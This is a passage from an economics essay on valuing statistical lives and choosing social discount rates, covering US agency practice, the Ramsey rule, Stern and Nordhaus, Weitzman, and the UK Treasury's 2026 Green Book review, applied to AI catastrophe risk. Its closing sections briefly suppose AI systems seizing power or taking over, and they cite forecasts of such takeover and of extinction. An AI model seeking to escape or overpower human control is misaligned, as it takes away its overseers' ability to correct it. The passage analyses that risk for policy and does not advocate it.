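An alternative is to value years of life. The usual method divides the VSL by the number of years a person can expect to live. Without discounting, a VSL of $10 million divided by 40 remaining years gives $250,000 a year. Preventing the death of somebody with ten years left is then worth $2.5 million instead of $10 million.

If analysts valued life-years instead of lives, the estimated benefit of preventing a catastrophe that killed people of all ages at random would change little, but the benefit of a policy that mainly protected old people would fall sharply. Catastrophe policy would therefore look better by comparison.

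The EPA does not recommend the method. The method requires every year of life to be worth the same, but the evidence on how the VSL changes with age is contradictory. Some studies find that it peaks in middle age, some that it rises with age, and others find no clear pattern. Valuing people differently by age has also been politically damaging. In 2003 the EPA applied a "senior discount" to people over 65 in its analysis of an air pollution plan, and agencies avoided anything similar after the outcry.

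In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that set the VSL for people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure, for use in sensitivity analysis. It withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026. In the Federal Register (2026), the commission objected that the supporting evidence came from only four surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that a person's VSL would halve on their eighteenth birthday. It also worried about appearing to inflate the benefits of regulation. An executive order of February 2025 had already made the commission, an independent agency, subject to OMB's guidance.

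The British figure of £70,000 is for one quality-adjusted life-year, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. Forty years in full health would come to £2.8 million before discounting. Analysts can use this measure to count injury and illness among survivors of a catastrophe, but not a healthy person's loss of all political freedom. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* treats the VSL, the value of a life-year and the value of a quality-adjusted year as three separate traditions, and proposes to link them through gains in life expectancy.

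### Air pollution deaths after January 2026

In January 2026, the EPA left health effects out of its gas turbine rule. The agency would stop calculating the monetary value of saving lives when it set new clean air rules, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported, but only for fine particles and ozone. According to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*, the agency wrote in its analysis that it would keep quantifying emissions but would not put a money value on the health benefits until it was confident enough in the modelling. It told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that it "will not be monetizing the impacts at this time".

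The EPA has not abolished the VSL. On January 26, after the rule was final, the agency still recommended on its website a value of $7.4 million (in 2006 dollars) for every analysis that seeks to quantify reductions in the risk of death, though it can choose not to quantify them.

The agency continued to count the costs, and its analysis put the turbine rule's cost to industry at about $22.6 million a year. At $10.7 million per life, the rule would break even if it prevented slightly more than two deaths a year. The analysis does not estimate how many deaths the rule would prevent, so a reader cannot tell whether it would break even. Economists outside the agency still make such estimates. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* calculated that repealing standards for cars and power plants would forgo about $780 billion in benefits from cleaner air, on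 top of the climate benefits.

Agencies have changed the VSL less than they have changed whether they use it. Between 2004 and 2008, the EPA's air office used a VSL that had not been peer reviewed and was about 11% below the agency's official one, then returned to the official value. The Department of Transportation's figure has risen every year since 2012, under presidents of both parties, and reached $14.2 million two months after the EPA stopped assigning a dollar value to deaths from fine particles and ozone. Leaving out deaths can remove most of a policy's estimated benefits, whereas an 11% change in the VSL rarely decides whether the policy passes. Congress also decides whether agencies weigh costs against benefits. The Safe Drinking Water Act is the only federal environmental statute that explicitly calls for a formal cost-benefit analysis, while the Clean Air Act forbids one for its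 air quality standards.

The uncertainty the EPA cited is real, because estimates of deaths from air pollution depend on models, but an agency can account for it by publishing a range. Leaving the figure out amounts to setting it at zero, which nobody believes is right. Estimates of deaths from an AI catastrophe are far more speculative than those for soot, so an official who wanted to leave them out could give the same reason with more justification.

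## The social discount rate and people born centuries from now

Discounting compounds, so it shrinks benefits centuries away far more than benefits decades away. If an analyst discounts lives at 3% a year, one life today counts as much as about 370 lives 200 years from now, or about 2.6 million lives 500 years from now. At 1%, one life today counts as much as about 145 lives 500 years from now.

These rates would defeat the future-generations argument even if officials gave standing to everyone who might ever live. The argument's 50 quadrillion future people would be born at a rate of 100 million a year. To find what a steady yearly amount is worth today when it continues almost indefinitely, an analyst divides it by the discount rate:

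100 million ÷ 0.03 = 3.3 billion

At a 3% discount rate, the 50 quadrillion future people count for as much as 3.3 billion people today, less than half the world's present population. All those born more than 500 years from now together add about 1,300 to that total, and those born more than 1,000 years from now add less than a thousandth of one person. The analysis therefore gives practically the same result whether humanity lasts for 1,000 years or 500 million.

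### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually explain the discount rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who wrote about how much a nation should save in 1928:

r = δ + μg

Here δ is pure time preference, the part of the rate that gives later wellbeing less weight only because it is later. The term g is expected yearly growth in consumption per person. Consumption covers everything people use, including unpriced goods such as clean air. The term μ is how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

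In *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?*, Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (2014) derive the rule by imagining a planner who wants to maximize total wellbeing over time and must decide how much to give up today for one extra dollar in year t.

1. An extra dollar does less for a richer person. The usual assumption is that its value is proportional to c^(−μ), where c is that person's consumption. If μ is 1, doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. If μ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter.
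2. Consumption grows at rate g, so in year t it is e^(gt) times today's level. An extra dollar then adds e^(−μgt) times as much wellbeing as it would today.
3. The planner gives wellbeing in year t a weight of e^(−δt).
4. Multiplying the two factors gives e^(−(δ + μg)t), so the planner discounts the dollar at a yearly rate of δ + μg.

For small rates, e^(−rt) is close to the 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t in the present-value formula.

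Someone who cares equally about every generation can accept the growth term, μg. If consumption grows by 1.3% a year, people in 200 years will be about 13 times as rich as we are. An extra dollar will add about 1/13 as much to their wellbeing as to ours if μ is 1, and about 1/175 as much if μ is 2. The reason for giving them less is the same as for giving less to a rich person than to a poor one today.

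The same reasoning gives more weight to later people if they turn out to be poorer. If consumption fell by 1% a year, with μ at 2 and no pure time preference, the discount rate would be −2%. A dollar for the survivors of a collapse would then count for more than a dollar now, whereas a fixed positive rate would count it for less. Tarsney, in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, concludes that over such long periods discount rates are at best a poor proxy for the ethical and economic considerations behind them.

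The value of μ is partly an ethical choice too. Arrow and colleagues interpret it as a limit on how much one generation should sacrifice to transfer income to another. A group twice as rich as another should give up at most $2 to provide the poorer group with $1 when μ is 1, and at most $4 when μ is 2. Economists have tried to infer μ from what governments do, but British income tax since the Second World War implies an average of 1.6, while foreign aid implies 0.7.

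### What the money could earn elsewhere

Governments also discount because of opportunity cost, the return that money would have earned in another use. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes this approach as comparing a project with what would happen if its resources went elsewhere. At a return of 3%, $1 million grows to about $370 million in 200 years. A project that costs $1 million now and gives people $100 million in 200 years would leave them worse off than investing the money would.

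In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves explains why a test based on the return on capital can give a different result from the Ramsey rule. The Ramsey rule is used to judge whether a project is better than consuming the money now, while the return on capital is used to judge whether it is better than another investment. If society saves too little, a project can pass under the Ramsey rule and still be worse than the best investment available.

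Opportunity cost is a good reason to discount only if someone makes the alternative investment and its proceeds reach the people affected. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a policy that will cause some children to be born with deformities. A government that plans to compensate them can set aside less money now for those born later, because the fund has longer to grow. If the government will never pay the compensation, it no longer has this reason to care less about the later children. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, although a fund could still pay for protection if the danger is far enough away.

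A low discount rate can make opportunity cost more important. *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, considers a social discount rate of 1.7% when capital earns 5.6%. Lost investment income then grows faster than discounting shrinks it, so each dollar of investment that a regulation displaced would count as a loss of about $1,900 over 200 years. That figure assumes that investors would have earned and reinvested 5.6% every year for the whole period, but the group is right that a low rate does not automatically favour policies with distant benefits.

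### Stern against Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate change for the British government that called for much faster cuts in emissions than most economic models had supported. William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known models, objected that this conclusion "arises because of an extreme assumption about discounting", as *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) recounts. Greaves also attributes their disagreement almost entirely to the discount rate.

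| | δ | μ | g | r | Value today of $1 million in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $62,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | $58 |

Pure time preference accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between the two rates. The rest comes from Nordhaus's higher values for growth and μ. Much of the ethical argument is still about pure time preference, because it is the only term that reduces the weight given to future people even when they are no better off than we are.

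Ramsey thought it ethically indefensible to discount the wellbeing of later generations. Many of the 13 economists in Arrow's group agree, but would discount for the chance that those generations never exist. Stern discounts wellbeing by 0.1% a year for the same reason. Parfit compares distance in time with distance in space. We have special duties to our families, who mostly live near us, but nobody concludes from this that harm matters less by some percentage for every yard between us and the victim.

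Greaves raises another problem. If the discount applies in both directions, deaths in the past were worse than deaths now, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, people's judgements change as time passes, even when they learn nothing new. In her example, Ben discounts his future pleasure by 60% a day but counts past and present pleasure equally. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. On Wednesday he regrets the choice, as he could have predicted on Monday.

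Some defenders of pure time preference appeal to partiality. Most people think they may favour their own children over strangers, and Arrow argued that a generation may likewise favour itself. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, acknowledges that moral philosophers broadly agree on a rate of zero, but suggests that they may have neglected partiality. Parfit accepts some partiality but doubts that it supports a constant yearly discount, because we might care more about our children than our grandchildren, but hardly more about the fifteenth generation than the sixteenth. He also thinks that partiality does not excuse grave harm. For example, a government that expected nuclear tests to kill several people should not move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the victims would be foreigners.

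Others argue that a rate of zero would require too much sacrifice from people alive today. Arrow calculated that under some plausible assumptions we would have to save more than two-thirds of our income for descendants who would be richer than we are. Nordhaus made a similar objection to Stern with an imaginary "wrinkle" in the climate that would reduce each year's consumption by 0.1%, starting in 200 years and continuing forever. On Stern's assumptions, people who consume $10,000 a year should cut this to $4,400 for one year to prevent the wrinkle, although it would only reduce their descendants' consumption from $130,000 to $129,870. The losses together count about 800 times as much as a single year's loss if δ is 0.1%, but only about 14 times as much if δ is 1%, which reduces the justified sacrifice to about $130.

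The large savings that Arrow calculated are a serious problem for anyone who thinks we must always maximise total wellbeing. Parfit's answer is to limit directly how much a generation has to sacrifice. A discount rate is a poor substitute for such a limit because it also applies when no extra sacrifice is required. If a government could prevent either a minor disaster soon or a major one much later, at the same cost, discounting could lead it to prevent the minor one. A higher μ would also reduce the savings, without any pure time preference.

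Nordhaus chooses δ and μ so that the discount rate matches market returns. Supporters of this approach say that interest rates show how much people will actually give up for the future, and that a democratic government should respect this instead of imposing a philosopher's view. But people who save for retirement are mostly deciding about their own lives, and people born in 2300 take no part in today's market.

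Market returns alone also cannot determine pure time preference (δ). With growth of 2%, a rate of 5% is consistent with Nordhaus's δ of 1% and μ of 2, and also with a δ of zero and a μ of 2.5. Both pairs give the same weight to money in 200 years but very different weights to wellbeing at that time.

Parfit sets the democratic argument aside because a majority can be wrong about what is morally important. Officials have a harder time doing so, because they have to decide both whether the majority is mistaken and whether to override it.

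### Discounting lives as distinct from money

The growth term gives no direct reason to discount lives. An extra $1,000 matters less to someone 13 times richer, but dying is no smaller a loss for her. Someone who accepts the growth term and rejects pure time preference would therefore discount money but not lives.

In official analyses, agencies usually convert lives into money and then discount the money. How much this discounts the lives depends on whether the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises over time. If it rises in proportion to income, it grows at g a year, and the effective discount rate on lives is:

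δ + μg − g = δ + (μ − 1)g

The result is 0.1% with Stern's figures and 3% with Nordhaus's. An analyst who keeps the VSL at today's level applies the full rate to lives, which is 1.4% with Stern's figures and 5% with Nordhaus's. The British government discounts years of healthy life at 1.5%, a lower rate than it uses for money. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend using the same rate for everything and adjusting the value of the benefit instead, which can produce the same answer.

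One argument for discounting lives as fast as money is that a government might otherwise put off saving them forever. Suppose it always costs $10 million to save a life and investments earn 3% a year. By waiting 24 years, the government could save two lives instead of one. If lives count equally whenever the government saves them, it should wait, and after 24 years it will have the same reason to wait again. But this assumes that saving a life never becomes more expensive and that the government will always have the chance to do it, which it won't if it waits too long to prevent an extinction.

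Parfit shows that discounting lives directly can produce strange results. He writes that at a 5% discount rate, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The correct figure is nearer 300 million, but the difference hardly affects his point. If we expect medicine to improve, we may lower our estimate of how many people a radiation leak in 400 years would kill, but any deaths it did cause would be just as bad as deaths today.

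Even a very low discount rate has a large effect on the future-generations argument. At 0.1%, a life in 500 years still counts for about 60% of a life today, but the 50 quadrillion future people together count for only as much as 100 billion people today. Future people count in full only at a rate of zero.

### Rates that decline with time

Martin Weitzman offered a reason to give the far future more weight even if we accept pure time preference. Nobody knows what the right discount rate will be in a century or two, because nobody knows how productive capital will be. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), he argues that an analyst should therefore average the discount factors (what a future dollar is worth today at each possible rate) instead of the rates themselves.

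Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, and a benefit of $1 arrives in 200 years:

1. At 1%, it is worth 1 ÷ 1.01^200 today, or about $0.137.
2. At 7%, it is worth 1 ÷ 1.07^200, or about $0.0000013.
3. The average of the two values is about $0.068.
4. The single rate that gives this value satisfies 1 ÷ (1 + r)^200 = 0.068, so r is about 1.35%.

If the analyst averaged the 1% and 7% discount rates, the result would be 4%, and the future dollar would be worth about 170 times less today than if the analyst averaged its present values at the two rates. Averaging the present values implies a discount rate that falls towards 1% as the benefit gets more distant, because the present value at 7% soon adds almost nothing to the average.

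| Years until $1 million arrives | Value at a constant 4% | Average value at 1% and 7% | Implied single rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $676,000 | $707,000 | 3.5% |
| 50 | $141,000 | $321,000 | 2.3% |
| 100 | $19,800 | $185,000 | 1.7% |
| 200 | $392 | $68,300 | 1.35% |
| 500 | less than 1 cent | $3,450 | 1.1% |

The decline in the discount rate depends on low rates persisting once they occur. Arrow and colleagues explain that if each year's rate were independent of the last, high and low years would offset each other and the implied rate would stay constant. Historical interest rates do persist, but how long they do so is uncertain. *Discounting the Distant Future* reports that uncertainty about rates multiplies the value of a benefit in 400 years by 7,000 in a model where rates wander without returning to an average, but by only 30 in a model where they eventually return. At a constant 4%,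 $1 million in 400 years is worth about 15 cents today. The first model would raise that to roughly $1,100, and the second to roughly $5.

Gollier (2009), in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?*, calls Weitzman's decision rule arbitrary. Weitzman averages what a future dollar is worth today, but an analyst could instead average what a dollar invested today would be worth in 200 years. In the example above, the 7% case would then dominate, because it turns one dollar into about $750,000, and the implied rate would be about 6.6% instead of 1.35%. *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* supports declining rates and shows that the two methods agree once people plan their consumption sensibly and the analyst adjusts the probabilities for risk. A world in which capital earns 7% for two centuries would be very rich, so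 an extra dollar would do little good there.

Weitzman's method restores much of the weight given to people born in the next few centuries, but little of the weight given to those born in the far future unless the lowest possible discount rate is zero. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the 50 quadrillion future people count for as much as about 5.7 billion people today. Those born more than 500 years from now account for about 35 million of that total, compared with about eight people at a constant 4% rate. Those born more than 2,000 years from now count for only about 11 people.

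A discount rate that falls to zero has a very different effect, because it stops reducing the weight of later lives. Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists what rate to use for climate policy, and used their answers to derive a schedule that begins at 4%, falls in steps to 1%, and reaches zero after 300 years. If an analyst applied this schedule to lives, everyone born more than 300 years from now would count for about 1/55 of a person today. The 50 quadrillion future lives would then count as much as about 900 trillion present ones, enough to outweigh everyone now alive.

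Officials would be unwise to rely so heavily on that final step. Arrow and colleagues object that many of the economists' answers reflected ethical disagreement rather than uncertainty about future interest rates, and averaging ethical views needs a different justification. Freeman and Groom advise the British Treasury not to use a standard discount rate for effects more than 125 years away, and instead to analyse directly how those effects would change welfare. They also warn that discounting cannot handle dangers that nobody can give a meaningful probability, and suggest that catastrophic disruption from AI might be one of them.

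## Catastrophe risk inside the discount rate

The Stern Review discounts later wellbeing by 0.1% a year because later generations may never exist. This is sensible for most public projects. A bridge benefits nobody after human extinction, so a planner who sees some chance of extinction each year should give the bridge's later benefits slightly less weight. For more than 20 years, the British government included a similar allowance of 1% a year in its own discount rate. The method fails for a policy that makes catastrophe less likely, because the policy changes the discount rate used to judge it.

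### The catastrophe term in the British rate

From 2003 until October 2026, the Treasury told departments to discount most costs and benefits at 3.5% a year. Freeman and Groom break this figure down using the Ramsey rule and one extra term, L:

r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

The Treasury's discount rate includes 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for expected growth and 1% for catastrophic risk, known as L. The Treasury assumed that L covered existential risk, each person's own risk of dying and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, but never specified how much of the 1% belonged to each. If all of it were extinction risk, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving the next century (0.99^100). The Treasury presumably did not believe this, but an analyst who wants to remove extinction risk from the rate can't tell how much to subtract.

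L, the allowance for catastrophic risk, mattered most for policies that save lives. Departments discounted health benefits at 1.5%, on the grounds that rising incomes are no reason to value later health less. Without the growth term, only pure time preference and L remained, so L made up two-thirds of the rate.

The standard rate fell to 3.0% in years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Since 2018, according to HM Treasury, analysts have also had to stop the calculation at 125 years. At 100 million births a year, 12.5 billion people would be born within that limit. The rest of the 50 quadrillion people in the future-generations argument would be left out of the calculation, whatever the discount rate.

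### How a policy changes its own discount rate

Suppose that every year brings the same chance, h, of a catastrophe that ends society, and that each year society survives is worth the same amount. Economists call h the hazard rate. The value of the future then follows in three steps:

1. The chance that society survives for t years is (1 − h)^t, which is close to e^(−ht) when h is small.
2. A year that far away is therefore worth e^(−ht) times as much as this year. Discounting at a rate of h gives the same number, which is why an analyst can treat the hazard as part of the discount rate.
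3. Adding up all the years gives a total of about 1/h.

If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, the future is worth about as much as 100 years without that risk. A policy that permanently halves the risk doubles the value of the future, so cutting it to 0.5% would raise that value to about 200 years.

An analyst who works from a fixed official rate can easily miss this. The table shows three ways of judging a policy that cuts the hazard from 1% to 0.5%, leaving out all other discounting:

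| How the analyst treats the hazard | Future without the policy | Future with the policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 1% in the discount rate and does nothing else | 100 years | 100 years | 0 |
| Keeps 1% in the discount rate and also estimates survival separately | 50 years | 67 years | 17 years |
| Takes the hazard out of the rate and estimates survival separately | 100 years | 200 years | 100 years |

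In the first row, the analyst has assumed that the danger stays the same, so a policy that reduces it appears useless. In the second, the analyst counts the danger twice and finds only a sixth of the true gain. The third row is correct. In general:

gain = sum over all years of (chance of survival with the policy − chance without it) × value of that year ÷ (1 + ρ)^t

Here ρ is the discount rate without any allowance for catastrophe. An analyst who uses this formula must estimate the risk of catastrophe and how far the policy would reduce it, whereas a fixed rate requires neither estimate.

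Halving the hazard doubles the value of the future only if ρ is zero. With pure time preference of 0.5%, it raises the value by half, from 67 years to 100. If ρ is 2.5%, the old British rate without L, the value rises from about 29 years to 33. The gain is also much smaller for an analyst who counts only people alive now. Someone who would otherwise live another 40 years can expect about 33 of them with a hazard of 1%, and about 36 with a hazard of 0.5%.

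### Stern, Ord and how long the danger lasts

Stern treats the hazard as fixed. That is reasonable for judging emissions cuts by their effect on people who will exist anyway, but not for judging a policy meant to lower the hazard. Ord also discounts later wellbeing only for the chance that humanity does not survive to enjoy it, but in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he asks how much reducing that chance would be worth.

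His estimates imply very different hazards depending on which dangers they include. He puts existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6 from all sources, and at about 1 in 10,000 from natural events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

| Hazard | Yearly rate | Chance of catastrophe in a century | Value of the future if the rate never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old British L, if all of it were extinction risk | 1% | 63% | 100 years |
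| Ord, all sources | 0.18% | 17% | 550 years |
| Stern | 0.1% | 10% | 1,000 years |
| Ord, natural events only | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1 million years |

In Ord's simplest model, where the risk is the same in every century, removing all the risk for one century and leaving later centuries as dangerous as before adds one century to the expected future, however large the risk is. A higher risk gives a policy more to remove but leaves a shorter future to protect, and the two effects cancel. The same is true for single years. With a 1% risk each year, removing the risk for one year saves 1% of an expected future of 100 years, which is one year.

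If the danger never falls, even a perfect policy that protects humanity for a century gains far less than the totals in the future-generations argument imply. Ord avoids this problem because he expects the danger to fall if humanity gets through the present period. If only natural risks remain after this century, the future beyond it is worth about a million years, and removing a 1-in-6 risk now is worth about 170,000 years.

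So a lot depends on whether later centuries will be safer. Ord's supporters can argue that surviving one dangerous technology may teach people how to control the next. Sceptics can reply that new inventions may be just as dangerous, and that nobody has evidence about the risks of the year 3000. Uncertainty favours Ord if the aim is to maximise expected value. If the annual hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% forever, the future is worth the average of 100 and 10,000 years, or 5,050 years. Nearly all of that comes from the optimistic case, much as Weitzman's lowest interest rate dominates his average. An official who relied on this figure would be spending money mostly because of a scenario that has an even chance of being wrong.

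### The 2026 review

The Treasury commissioned Freeman and Groom in December 2025 to review its discount rate, and they reported on June 30, 2026. They recommend a rate of 3% for standard projects over the first 30 years. They build it up in three steps:

1. For benefits that carry no risk, the Ramsey rule gives 0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%), or 2.375%. The lower growth rate reflects slower growth in recent decades.
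2. They subtract 0.5 percentage points for rare economic disasters, which leaves 1.875%. They round this up to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' rules.
3. They add a premium of 1% because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well.

The premium is still labelled L and still set at 1%, but it no longer reflects the chance that society ends. The risk of disaster now lowers the discount rate, whereas in the old formula it raised it, because the two adjustments concern different disasters. Extinction would leave nobody to enjoy a project's benefits, so the chance of it is a reason to give later benefits less weight. A severe depression would leave people alive but poorer, and an extra pound would do them more good, so that risk is a reason to give later benefits more weight.

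Freeman and Groom extend this reasoning to "social insurance", their term for projects that protect society against severe shocks and bring their greatest benefits when the economy is in sharp decline. Their examples include pandemic preparedness and measures to prevent the largest terrorist attacks. For these projects they replace the premium of 1% with one of −0.5%, which gives a discount rate of 1.5%. This matches the old rate for health benefits only by coincidence. Householders follow similar reasoning when they pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, because the payout would come when they needed it most.

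Both of the new rates fall over time. The standard rate drops to 2.5% in year 31 and 2.25% in year 76, and the social-insurance rate to 1.0% and 0.75%. A benefit of £1 million would then be worth the following today:

| Years until the benefit arrives | Old rates | New standard rates | Social-insurance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £709,000 | £744,000 | £862,000 |
| 30 | £356,000 | £412,000 | £640,000 |
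| 50 | £197,000 | £251,000 | £524,000 |
| 100 | £51,000 | £78,000 | £339,000 |

A benefit 100 years away is worth about 8% of its undiscounted value at the standard rates and 34% at the social-insurance rates. Classifying a project as social insurance therefore raises the value of its distant benefits far more than the cut from 3.5% to 3% does.

The review recommends no standard rate beyond 125 years because small errors compound too much over such periods. At 200 years, discounting at 2.5% rather than 2% divides a benefit's present value by about 2.7. Analysing welfare directly would at least remove the old cut-off, after which benefits counted for nothing, though it would not settle whether people who might never exist have standing. Freeman and Groom would also stop testing very long-term projects with pure time preference set to zero, and would instead have departments publish the undiscounted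 benefits for each period so that people can debate fairness between generations separately.

They also advise against standard discounting for irreversible changes, "such as extinction or lock-in", and prefer real-options methods. The passage is about the environment, so they probably meant the extinction of other species, but the reasoning applies to human extinction too. A real-options analysis puts a value on being able to decide later, when more is known. Suppose a government could license a new technology now. There is a 90% chance that it is safe and worth £100 million, and a 10% chance that it does £500 million of irreversible damage. Licensing it has an expected value of £40 million (90 − 50), so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

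But suppose five years of research would show whether the technology is safe. The government could wait for the result and license the technology only if it is safe. At a discount rate of 3%, that plan is worth £90 million ÷ 1.03^5, or about £78 million, before the cost of the research. Immediate licensing passes the ordinary test only because the analyst has not compared it with waiting. But if the government learns nothing from the research and grants the licence anyway, the five-year delay reduces the value from £40 million to about £35 million.

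### What the Treasury adopted

The Treasury announced in September 2026 that it would cut the rate to 3% as part of a plan to boost investment, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut in the Budget, and on October 28 HM Treasury updated the Green Book to reflect the new approach to discounting. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reported that ministers had accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Ministers also promised to review the rate every five years.

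These totals show that ministers did not accept three recommendations, but not whether the social-insurance rate was one of them. The 3% rate is British policy. It is safest to treat the 1.5% rate and the review's advice on very distant effects and irreversible changes as recommendations whose adoption is unconfirmed.

### Whether AI safety would count as social insurance

Under the review's proposal, a department that wanted the 1.5% rate would have to persuade the Treasury to make an exception. Work to prevent an AI catastrophe would easily meet one condition, because it protects society as a whole against a severe danger. The department would find it harder to show that the work would bring its greatest benefits during an economic decline.

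Some preparation for AI risks would probably count as social insurance. Criminals might use AI to design a pathogen or to shut down power grids and payment systems. Vaccine stockpiles and backup systems would then help people when the disaster had already made them poorer. It would be hard to treat pandemic preparedness as social insurance but not preparation for a pandemic that someone started with the help of AI.

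The case is weaker for research on keeping very capable AI systems under control. A system that could seize power from governments could probably also do much of the world's paid work, so the danger might well arrive during an economic boom. If AI progress stalled instead, people would be poorer and the research would have little to prevent. Its benefits would therefore tend to come when society was rich, whereas insurance pays out when people are worse off. In an earlier paper for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom noted that benefits that rise with consumption growth may call for a higher discount rate.

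One could object that the catastrophe itself would make people poor, however rich they had been the year before. But a stockpile helps people during a disaster, whereas successful safety research stops the disaster from happening, so the people it benefits go on living in the boom. Whether the analyst should value the benefit at the incomes of the boom or those of the collapse makes a large difference. Suppose people consume £20,000 a year today, would consume £40,000 in an AI boom, and would fall to £10,000 in a collapse. Preventing the collapse saves each of them £30,000 a year. With the review's figure of 1.25 for μ, an extra pound is worth about £0.42 in the boom and £2.38 in the collapse, compared with £1 today:

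| How the analyst values the £30,000 | Value in today's terms |
|---|---|
| Every pound at its value in the boom | £12,600 |
| Every pound at its value in the collapse | £71,400 |
| Each pound at its own value, from £10,000 up to £40,000 | £27,900 |

The last row shows the true loss of wellbeing. An adjusted discount rate cannot reproduce it reliably, because discounting assumes that a project is too small to change how rich society is. Freeman and Groom recommend explicit welfare analysis for projects that may change the growth rate of the whole economy, and AI policy seems to fit that description. In *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), the Green Book working group of the IFoA, the actuaries' professional body, similarly lists technological innovation among the policy challenges that can involve transformational change.

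Extinction and permanent loss of control fit the social-insurance category even less well. Extinction leaves no poor survivors for whom an extra pound would be especially valuable. And if AI systems took power but kept everyone fed, there might be no economic decline. A department would therefore have its strongest case for using the lower rate on emergency measures that limit the damage after an AI disaster has begun, and a weaker case for using it on research that might prevent the disaster.

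## Whether discounting matters if an AI catastrophe could come within decades

The discount rate matters much less for a catastrophe in the 2030s than for one in the 2300s. US agencies have applied rates of 2%, 3% and 7% to regulations since 2023. At those rates, a benefit keeps the following share of its value:

| Years until the benefit arrives | 2% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
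| 20 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% cuts the present value of a benefit ten years away by about a third, and of one 30 years away by about two-thirds. Estimates of the risk differ by far more. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

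Some researchers at AI companies give much higher probabilities for human extinction, a worse outcome. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of these estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

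An analyst can discount the panel's forecasts directly. Suppose that the risk builds up evenly within each period, starting from the end of 2026, and that a catastrophe would do the same damage whenever it came:

| AI progress | Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Discounted at 3% | Discounted at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2% | 0.95% | 0.51% |
| Rapid | 10% | 4.9% | 2.8% |

Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% cuts the discounted risk by a little under half, while moving from the slow-progress scenario to the rapid-progress one multiplies it by about five. The discount rate mainly affects later risk. Half of the risk falls after 2050 in both scenarios, but at 7% that half makes up only about a tenth of the discounted total.

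### When very capable AI might arrive

The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the professional. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median date of 2047.

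The panel answered in April and May 2026. In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published much earlier dates than the panel's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They relied most on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

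Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. It does not settle whether such automation would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else, since that might require data that is slow to collect. Others have moved their predicted dates earlier. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

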